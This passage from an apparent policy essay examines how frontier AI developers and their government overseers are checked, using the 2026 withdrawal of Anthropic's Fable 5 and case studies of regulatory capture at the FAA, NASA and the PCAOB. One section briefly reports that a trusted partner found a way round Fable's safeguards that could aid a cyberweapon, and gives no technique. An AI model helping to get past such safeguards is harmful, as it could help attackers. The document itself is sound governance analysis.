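Using the committee's power to halt a model could be very expensive. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If halting a model cut that value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $70 billion, including about $18 billion lost by the foundation, the charity to which the committee belongs. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but they are much less directly involved in the decision to release a model.

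Anthropic's investors can also influence the company without votes. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times its pre-offering cash and the offering's proceeds combined. Unless revenue grows fast enough to pay for these commitments, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors, who could refuse or demand a lower share price.

The committee's power to halt a release is more usable than the power OpenAI's board tried to exercise in 2023, because halting one release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and staff are less likely to threaten to resign over a three-month delay. Both companies could make their internal checks easier to judge by having directors record their decision, the evidence they saw and any objections before every major launch, and by showing these records to outside auditors. If the auditors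 found that directors had approved every model within a day, based on a two-page summary from its managers, they would know that the check gave little protection.

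## Checks on the government as overseer

If neither a developer's board nor its auditors will stop a dangerous model, the government may have to. But an official who can stop a model can also use that power to favour one company, punish another for its views or hide the government's own mistakes. In June 2026, the US government took two models off the market and delayed a third, although there was no statute on licensing AI.

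### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on vetting the most advanced AI models. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology.

Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to test how well a model can hack, and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. All this is voluntary, and the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence.

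Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long these partners may have exclusive access to a model. The government and a developer could therefore keep a model from everyone else indefinitely. Large developers might welcome this, because it would reward their partners and make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

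### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

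*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the main account of the government's reasons, which comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. If this account is right, the government tried a milder remedy first and had reason to act quickly.

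Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the method had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later reviewed Amazon's report with the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the report included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model the company tested could reproduce it, including much weaker ones. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Commerce withdrew its controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July.

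The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says that CAISI, the federal testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own technical case, so outsiders cannot tell whether it overreacted or knew something it could not disclose.

They also cannot rule out that the government acted on a grudge. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still fighting over this in court. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose such controls on comparable models. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have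 been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which it had mostly used in AI to restrict chip sales. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

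Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that export rules cover people who only use a model. The rules apply when someone "releases" technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

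The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. He finds the legal basis plausible overall. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

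### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay somewhat weakens the suspicion that officials were singling out Anthropic, though OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order. It also shows that a voluntary system may have little need for a written penalty, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

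The administration completed its framework for such reviews around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis, then sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's concern that officials were choosing which companies could sell their products, and which customers got them first, without oversight from Congress. The government soon released 132 pages, but they disclosed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

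On 30 October, the government withheld everything else it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. Two of them are the seven-page framework itself and a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared for early access. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch.

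The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. These reasons could justify removing some passages, but they are less convincing as grounds for withholding every sentence of the framework, including how long a review takes and whether a company can appeal.

### Six safeguards

Some critics don't want the government to have the power to stop a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any such federal power will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. But the government stopped Fable without any new law, so refusing to pass one does not remove the power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst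 version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. A statute could at least add safeguards, six of which would have made a difference in June.

**Written findings.** Officials would have to state in writing what the model can do, what evidence they have, and why a milder remedy would not be enough. In June, they would have had to explain what an attacker could do with Fable that they could not do with other public models. Officials could put dangerous details in a classified annex for judges and legislators. American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so a written finding would also stop officials from inventing a better reason later.

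**Expiry dates.** Officials must justify an order again to keep it past its expiry date, whereas an order without one can continue because nobody gets round to lifting it. The FRONTIER Act would set expiry dates for its emergency orders. But renewal can become routine. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, more than 40 times. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, as would requiring a judge's approval for any renewal after the second.

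**Court review.** Courts can make the government show its evidence to a judge it cannot dismiss. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it has much less chance to argue that officials misjudged the danger. Another firm, Legion Legaltech, filed one of the lawsuits against the June order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Developers may also hesitate to sue an agency that will soon review their next model, so the law should let affected customers sue too.

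Congress can question officials in private about evidence they can't publish. Several senators wrote to the administration about its framework, but the administration doesn't have to answer. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should also be able to override an order restricting a model. That would be difficult because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a measure that the president can veto. An easier option would be for long restrictions to expire unless Congress approves them, but a dangerous model could then return if Congress is too divided to vote.

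**Published methods.** The government could publish the dangers it tests for, the result that triggers a restriction, the deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners. Developers could then design their safeguards to meet a known threshold, and outsiders could check whether officials treat two companies alike. The tests themselves could stay secret, just as an examining board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing the questions. Otherwise a company could train its model to pass a known test, and a list of hacking tasks might help attackers.

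**Protected terms of office.** If the president can dismiss an agency head only for misconduct or neglect, the agency head can refuse a president's request to clear a friend's model or to block a critic's. The Supreme Court has now largely ruled out this protection for the heads of federal agencies that regulate companies.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without relying on any of these grounds, and she sued.

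On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted its controls on Fable, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's argument that officials remain accountable to the president, "and the President to the people", only if the president can remove them in this way. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. However, they can do so only every four years, and few would base their vote on how an agency treated one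 AI company.

The three dissenting justices objected that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

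The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning covers agencies that issue binding rules, decide cases against companies or sue them in the government's name. An AI regulator with the power to block a model would almost certainly be covered. It is less clear whether the reasoning covers a body that only tests models or investigates accidents and publishes its findings, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power. Congress might therefore have more success protecting testers and investigators than protecting regulators.

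The Congressional Research Service describes other ways to limit a president's control. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require a *quorum*, a minimum number of members who must take part in a decision, or a supermajority. If an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to block a model, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. The president could still dismiss that party's two members, but the remaining three would be too few to block a model.

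This protects companies against political orders, but a president who wanted no regulation could paralyse the commission in the same way. One solution would be to let a single official impose a restriction for a few days but require four votes to extend it. The commission could then still respond to an emergency, and a president without help from the other party could misuse the power only briefly.

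### Why separate overseers are harder to corrupt

The other way to limit one overseer is to have several. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a formal case for this in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). They considered regulators who might hide what they learn about a company from the government in return for a bribe or favour. A single regulator who knows everything relevant can work out how much silence is worth to the company and demand that much in return, so the government must offer that regulator a large reward to stay honest.

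If two regulators each learn only part of the information about the company, neither knows what the other has found, so each must bargain without knowing how much the company stands to gain. This makes corrupt deals less profitable, and the government can spend less to keep both regulators honest. The argument depends on the regulators not pooling their information and bargaining together. Having two regulators also costs more than having one and can duplicate work.

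The same reasoning applies when an official starts the corrupt bargain. If one office tests models, sets the threshold and orders withdrawals, its head can offer a developer an easy review in return for a political favour. If CAISI published its test results, a second agency decided what to do and a court could review the decision, that offer would be worth less because no single official could guarantee an easy review. In 2026, though, all the federal agencies involved ultimately answered to the same president, so they were less separate than they looked.

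### When every reviewer relies on the same data

Several reviewers can also catch more honest mistakes, provided they make different ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent

But in the virus case, a manager might show all three only the second, milder test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all the reviewers rely on the same misleading company data and therefore miss the fault. In the other 80 percent of cases they work independently, as before. The chance that all three miss it is now

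0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent

The risk is about eight times higher than the first calculation suggested. Three reviewers still do better than one, who would miss the fault 44 percent of the time under the same conditions. But adding a fourth reviewer would reduce the risk only to about 21 percent, while halving the chance of shared bad data would reduce it to about 12 percent. Letting one of the existing reviewers run new tests or search the company's logs is therefore more useful than hiring another who reads the same report.

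More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models and any one of them can block a launch, they will block about 27 percent of safe models. Requiring two objections cuts that to about 3 percent, but more than a fifth of dangerous models would get through even if the reviewers worked independently. As a compromise, any reviewer could publish an objection and trigger a short delay, but two would have to agree on a longer ban.

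Fable shows both effects. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked its safeguards before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a new technique. If Anthropic is right about how little harm that technique could do, the finding was also a false alarm that made the model unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks.

### One national rule or several

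State governments are the main American overseers the president cannot dismiss. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at many of their AI laws. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Trump’s Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)* describes a task force under the attorney general to challenge such laws in court, and conditions on federal funding for states that keep them. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

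Congress can override a state law, but the president cannot do so by order. Morrison Foerster notes that the December order also asked White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part.

The order's first argument for a single rule, as DWT (2025) summarises it, is that state laws form a "patchwork". A company has to track each law and may need to report the same incident to several offices on different deadlines. Developers tend to release one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who have no vote there. The federal government also has classified tests and intelligence about foreign attackers that a state agency can't match.

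One reason to have several rules is that nobody yet knows which will work. Illinois will require audits, California is considering having the state assign evaluators, and other states can copy whichever approach catches more problems. States are also a backup if federal officials are lenient, understaffed or under political pressure. *Slaughter* makes that backup more valuable, because a president who wants a favoured developer left alone can now dismiss commissioners who disagree but cannot dismiss California's attorney general.

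But states have their own interests. California benefits from the taxes and jobs of the developers based there. Its governor's office had also promoted a half-price deal on Claude for state agencies, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An official who saves money through such a deal may be slower to investigate the company that offered it.

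California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically and rely heavily on what developers report. Complying with all three therefore costs less than complying with a true patchwork of laws would, but the three states also add less protection than three independent overseers should. If a developer wrongly decides that an event doesn't qualify, all three may miss it. An audit in Illinois or an assigned evaluator in California would add much more protection, because each could find evidence that the developer had not reported.

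American banking offers some evidence on federal override of state law. In 2004, the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory lending. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made such exemptions harder to grant. But state-supervised lenders also made many of the worst loans, so state oversight did not guarantee safe lending.

Congress could combine a national rule with several overseers by setting one definition of an incident, one reporting form and a minimum standard for audits, then letting states enforce them and gather their own evidence. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by giving state attorneys general an optional role in enforcement, but it would not let states require their own audits if the federal ones proved too lenient.

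The Clean Air Act lets California, with federal permission, set stricter emission rules for new cars than the federal ones. Other states may adopt California's rules but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two standards. An AI law could likewise let one state set stricter rules and others adopt them. But the permission would need protection from federal politics. In 2025, Congress and Trump revoked several of California's permissions for its car rules.

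## Why oversight bodies weaken after success

An overseer can also fail by gradually ceasing to use its powers, and an industry's success encourages this in two ways. A profitable industry gains *influence* because it can pay lobbyists, hire the best experts and make friends in government. *Complacency* sets in when the industry is safe, because even people who take no money from it start to see oversight as a needless expense. These problems need different remedies, since a ban on gifts and job offers does nothing about an honest official who has stopped expecting accidents.

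### Do agencies decay with age?

The political scientist Marver Bernstein described the decline as a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger over an abuse leads to a new commission, which is zealous but inexperienced. Once the public loses interest, the commission turns to the industry for support and avoids conflict with it. Eventually it mostly protects the companies it was meant to control.

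Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because an older commission would be more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter is evidence of what Olney expected, but not of what the commission later did.

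Most of the evidence is against the life-cycle theory. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, argued that the railroad commission's history ran the opposite way, because railroads had supported the original law, which helped them fix prices, and later amendments tended to favour them less. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their whole lives and found that older agencies were no more captured or rigid than younger ones and had not necessarily lost political support. Weingast (1978) also tentatively rejected the theory after studying agencies' budgets.

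Posner suggested a different reason for decline. Bargaining among hundreds of legislators is slow, so as new problems arise, legislators have less time to supervise the agencies they created earlier. If he is right, an AI regulator could weaken without any pressure from developers, because Congress was busy with newer problems.

### Capture by industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. On this view, companies get their way because they have more reason to organise than the public does. Suppose weaker audits would save each of five AI developers $50 million a year and cost each of 100 million people $5 a year in added risk. The public would lose $500 million a year, twice what the developers would gain. But each developer would have good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while hardly anyone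 would write to a legislator over $5.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with the idea. An essay in ProMarket objects to Stigler's words "as a rule", since plenty of regulation does not fit his theory. Carpenter and Moss add that Stigler's followers often infer a rule's purpose from who benefits. Anyone who looks for beneficiaries will find them, because almost any rule helps somebody.

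Carpenter and Moss want three kinds of evidence before anyone diagnoses capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases, because companies seldom leave a record of their intentions. They also think capture is usually partial. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none, so abolishing the agency would make matters worse. Stigler worried mainly about companies using rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss observe that recent complaints are more often about *corrosive capture*, in which an industry gets the rules loosened or left unenforced.

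### Attention that fades after a crisis

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, attributes the weakening of financial regulation to industry influence and fading public attention. Investors are numerous and badly organised, so the financial industry usually gets its way. After a crash, ambitious politicians can rally the public long enough to pass a strict law. Once the crisis has passed, officials apply the law hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually relax it. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

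The danger of a general financial collapse is especially easy to neglect. Even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks, because limits on risk can reduce lending and employment. Catastrophic AI risk could be neglected in the same way, since voters will notice a better product sooner than a small fall in the chance of disaster.

Critics of the reform laws passed after a financial crash argue that legislators write them badly in the panic, so some of the later loosening corrects mistakes. Coffee grants that these laws often have flaws, but thinks legislators usually fix the flaws quickly. Coffee (2018) reported that since 2012 American policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation, including a rollback of the tests of whether banks could survive a slump. Europe did not seem to be going through the same cycle of reform and loosening, so the cycle may not be inevitable.

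*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how oversight can weaken without lobbying. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas burned through seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had originally expected no gas to damage the seals. When they found damage after an early flight, they analysed it and judged it tolerable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made slightly worse damage look normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules.

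### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA must certify every new type of airliner, but it has long relied on manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. A 2005 rule let companies select and manage these employees. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

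The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that about 15 more could follow over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing developed the fix.

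A House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived possible undue pressure.

Influence and complacency both contributed. American airlines had gone about nine years without a passenger death in an accident, which made delegation look safe. Boeing had lobbied for a law, passed weeks before the first crash, that pushed the FAA to delegate more. The case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the FAA also lacked staff and had been expanding delegation for years, so it is hard to say how much of the shift Boeing caused. The capture was weak in their terms, because flying was still far safer than it would have been without a regulator.

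In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act for it and banned managers from interfering with them. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. These changes did not prevent the panel failure of January 2024, for which investigators partly blamed the FAA.

The FAA has since returned some of this authority. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, let the company issue final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, and raised the limit on monthly MAX production from 38 to 42. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the factory floor, where faults begin. Alternating could also provide a check on Boeing, because if the FAA kept finding faults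 in its weeks and Boeing found few in its own, that would suggest Boeing was being lenient.

### Columbia and the use of past success

NASA both operated the shuttle and oversaw its safety, so the influence of a rich industry explains less of what went wrong there than at Boeing. The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. NASA's own requirements said that debris should not hit the shuttle. But foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and every shuttle had survived it. Managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights. When engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing while it was in orbit, managers did not obtain them.

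The accident board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes. It also criticised a 1995 review led by the former flight director Christopher Kraft. That review had called the shuttle mature and reliable, and had advised NASA to cut back on safety checks it considered excessive.

Simple arithmetic shows why a good record can mislead. If each flight has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is

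(1 − *p*)^*n*

NASA flew 87 safe missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of a run that long was 42 percent. AI developers have shorter records. A company whose releases each carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would have a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 releases without one.

NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the Columbia accident board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. It therefore proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would decide which events counted as anomalies, so a manager who was behind schedule could no longer declare foam strikes acceptable. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready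 to launch.

NASA created such an authority, but soon moved its powers to senior engineers at its field centres. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. That record is weak evidence that the remedy worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was two in three.

### A programme that stayed strict

The Columbia board cited SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a model. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After that, it lost only one, in 1968: the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

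SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a submarine surface in an emergency. A submarine cannot dive without restriction until the Navy has documentary evidence that each of these parts meets the standard, so nobody has to decide that a particular boat deserves scrutiny. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement on their own. Staff also retrain every year on how the Thresher was lost, which counters complacency.

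The programme also has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. The Navy is the shipyards' main customer and its own sailors serve on the submarines, so it gains little from lenient inspections.

Even so, SUBSAFE missed a serious fraud. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017. No submarine sank as a result, but the paperwork had looked good throughout. An oversight body with strict rules about evidence still needs somebody to repeat some of the tests.

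### The shrinking of the PCAOB

Congress created the PCAOB after Enron to inspect auditors. Companies fund it through a compulsory fee, and its members serve staggered terms. Reformers often recommend both safeguards, but they have not protected the PCAOB since 2025.

That year, House Republicans tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told a senator the commission "won't miss a beat", but conceded that it had found only $100 million towards the board's $400 million budget (Roland, 2025, *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*). The attempt failed in the Senate. The board then voted to cut its own budget and workforce (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*).

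In January 2026 the SEC approved cutting the PCAOB's budget to $362.1 million and its chair's pay by 52 percent, to about $323,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* records one board member's concern about keeping talented staff. The SEC also replaced the chair and most of the members, though JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such turnover is common after a change of administration. The board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12 percent less than in 2025, but the SEC must still approve it.

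Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that enforcement will focus on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This would concentrate scarce investigators on cases where investors lost money. But an auditor who skipped essential checks on an honest company would attract less attention, even though the auditor's next client might be dishonest.

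Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, defends the cuts as a first step in returning the board to its core mission and argues that every regulator must keep reassessing its methods. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports better results for the six largest firms, which is some evidence that audits are improving. These results could mean that the board had grown larger than necessary, or that its pressure was working. Inspectors examine audits from earlier years, so it will take time to see whether quality falls after the cuts.

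The board still enforces its rules. In November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It imposed record fines as recently as 2024, more than two decades after its creation, which doesn't fit a theory of steady decay with age. Coffee's theory fits better, but elections seem to have mattered as much as fading memories of Enron. Calling this capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that audit firms sought the cuts and helped cause them.

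### Influence in the AI industry

AI developers and their investors already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favours one national framework over separate state rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

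Anthropic's donation complicates the usual theory, in which the industry has the money and the public's defenders have none. But an oversight movement that relies on one developer's money may find it hard to oppose that developer, which could also stop giving.

Developers can influence even unpaid evaluators because they can end the evaluators' access. Carpenter and Moss distinguish threats of retaliation from bribes because a threat can deter an overseer who wants to serve the public.

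Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to think like its staff. In 1961, Bernstein's *The Regulatory Process* suggested that safety regulators' views tend to converge with those of the companies, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. His report quoted an employee who had seen capture set in within three weeks. Close contact doesn't always make reviewers lenient, though. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still reached a conclusion that the company had resisted in August. Rotating reviewers between developers would reduce the risk, but it would also sacrifice some of the knowledge they build up.

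People also move between developers and their overseers. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR grew out of, was an original trustee of Anthropic's trust and worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Few people have the necessary expertise, so a strict ban on such moves would leave overseers short of staff.

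Studies disagree on whether officials who later move to private jobs are tougher or more lenient beforehand. Posner argued that officials who hope for private jobs have reason to show that they are good at their work. A 2015 study of SEC lawyers broadly supported this, finding that those who later joined law firms had mostly been tougher in enforcement. But a 2018 study of American patent examiners found that they granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Officials may benefit from being tough if their next employer wants a skilled opponent of the government, but from being lenient if it is the company under review. For AI, the riskier move is therefore from an evaluator to a developer it has just assessed. A waiting period could apply only to that move.

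### Why developers endorse audits

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. The company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic had proposed binding evaluations in June.

The favourable explanation is that these companies take the risks seriously but would fall behind if they alone paid for safety, so they want a rule that binds their rivals too. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far. Its high thresholds would exempt most AI companies, so it would do little to keep out small competitors.

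Sceptics can point to the rest of Olney's letter, where he valued the railroad commission because it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision stayed almost entirely nominal. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers and face no new state audit rules. Carpenter and Moss describe federal override of state rules as a favourite method of deregulation under President George W. Bush.

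Large companies can also bear the cost of rules more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that this is true even when the rules do some good. The requirement to prove that drugs are safe and effective burdens small innovators most, and the banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

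The specific rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its general endorsement of oversight. A developer that wanted only nominal supervision would try to choose its own auditor, avoid any power to block its models and eliminate state laws. In its June plan, OpenAI proposed to override state rules and included no power to block models, while Anthropic accepted such a power and wanted to leave states more freedom. The sceptical explanation therefore fits OpenAI better, although Anthropic may expect to pass tests that would delay its rivals.

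### Features that might make oversight last

Lawmakers can try to protect an overseer while public concern is high, and the most common proposal is to secure its funding. The PCAOB's compulsory fee protects its funding from audit firms, but not from the SEC, which approves its budget. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve to spare it the yearly budget process, but in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. Such funding protects an agency from the companies it regulates and from routine budget fights, but not from a government determined to weaken it. An AI law could set the fee as a share of developers' spending on computing power, so that the overseer's budget grew with the industry and any official who wanted to cut it would have to do so openly.

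The evidence for fixed terms is weaker. Fixed terms did not keep the PCAOB's members in office, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress can do little to protect the heads of a federal AI regulator from being fired. They may still help in state agencies and private bodies. An oversight power can also last longer if no one can remove it without an outsider's consent, as when two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control.

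Scheduled outside reviews would address Posner's problem of distracted legislators, but someone must act on the findings. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight of delegated work in 2011 and 2015, before either MAX crash. NASA's standing safety panel warned about the shuttle before Columbia was lost, and NASA removed five of the panel's nine members. NASA said it wanted new people, but some of the removed members thought it wanted less criticism. Reviews of an AI overseer should therefore go to the legislature as well as the agency, with a deadline for a public reply, and the agency should have no role in choosing the reviewers.

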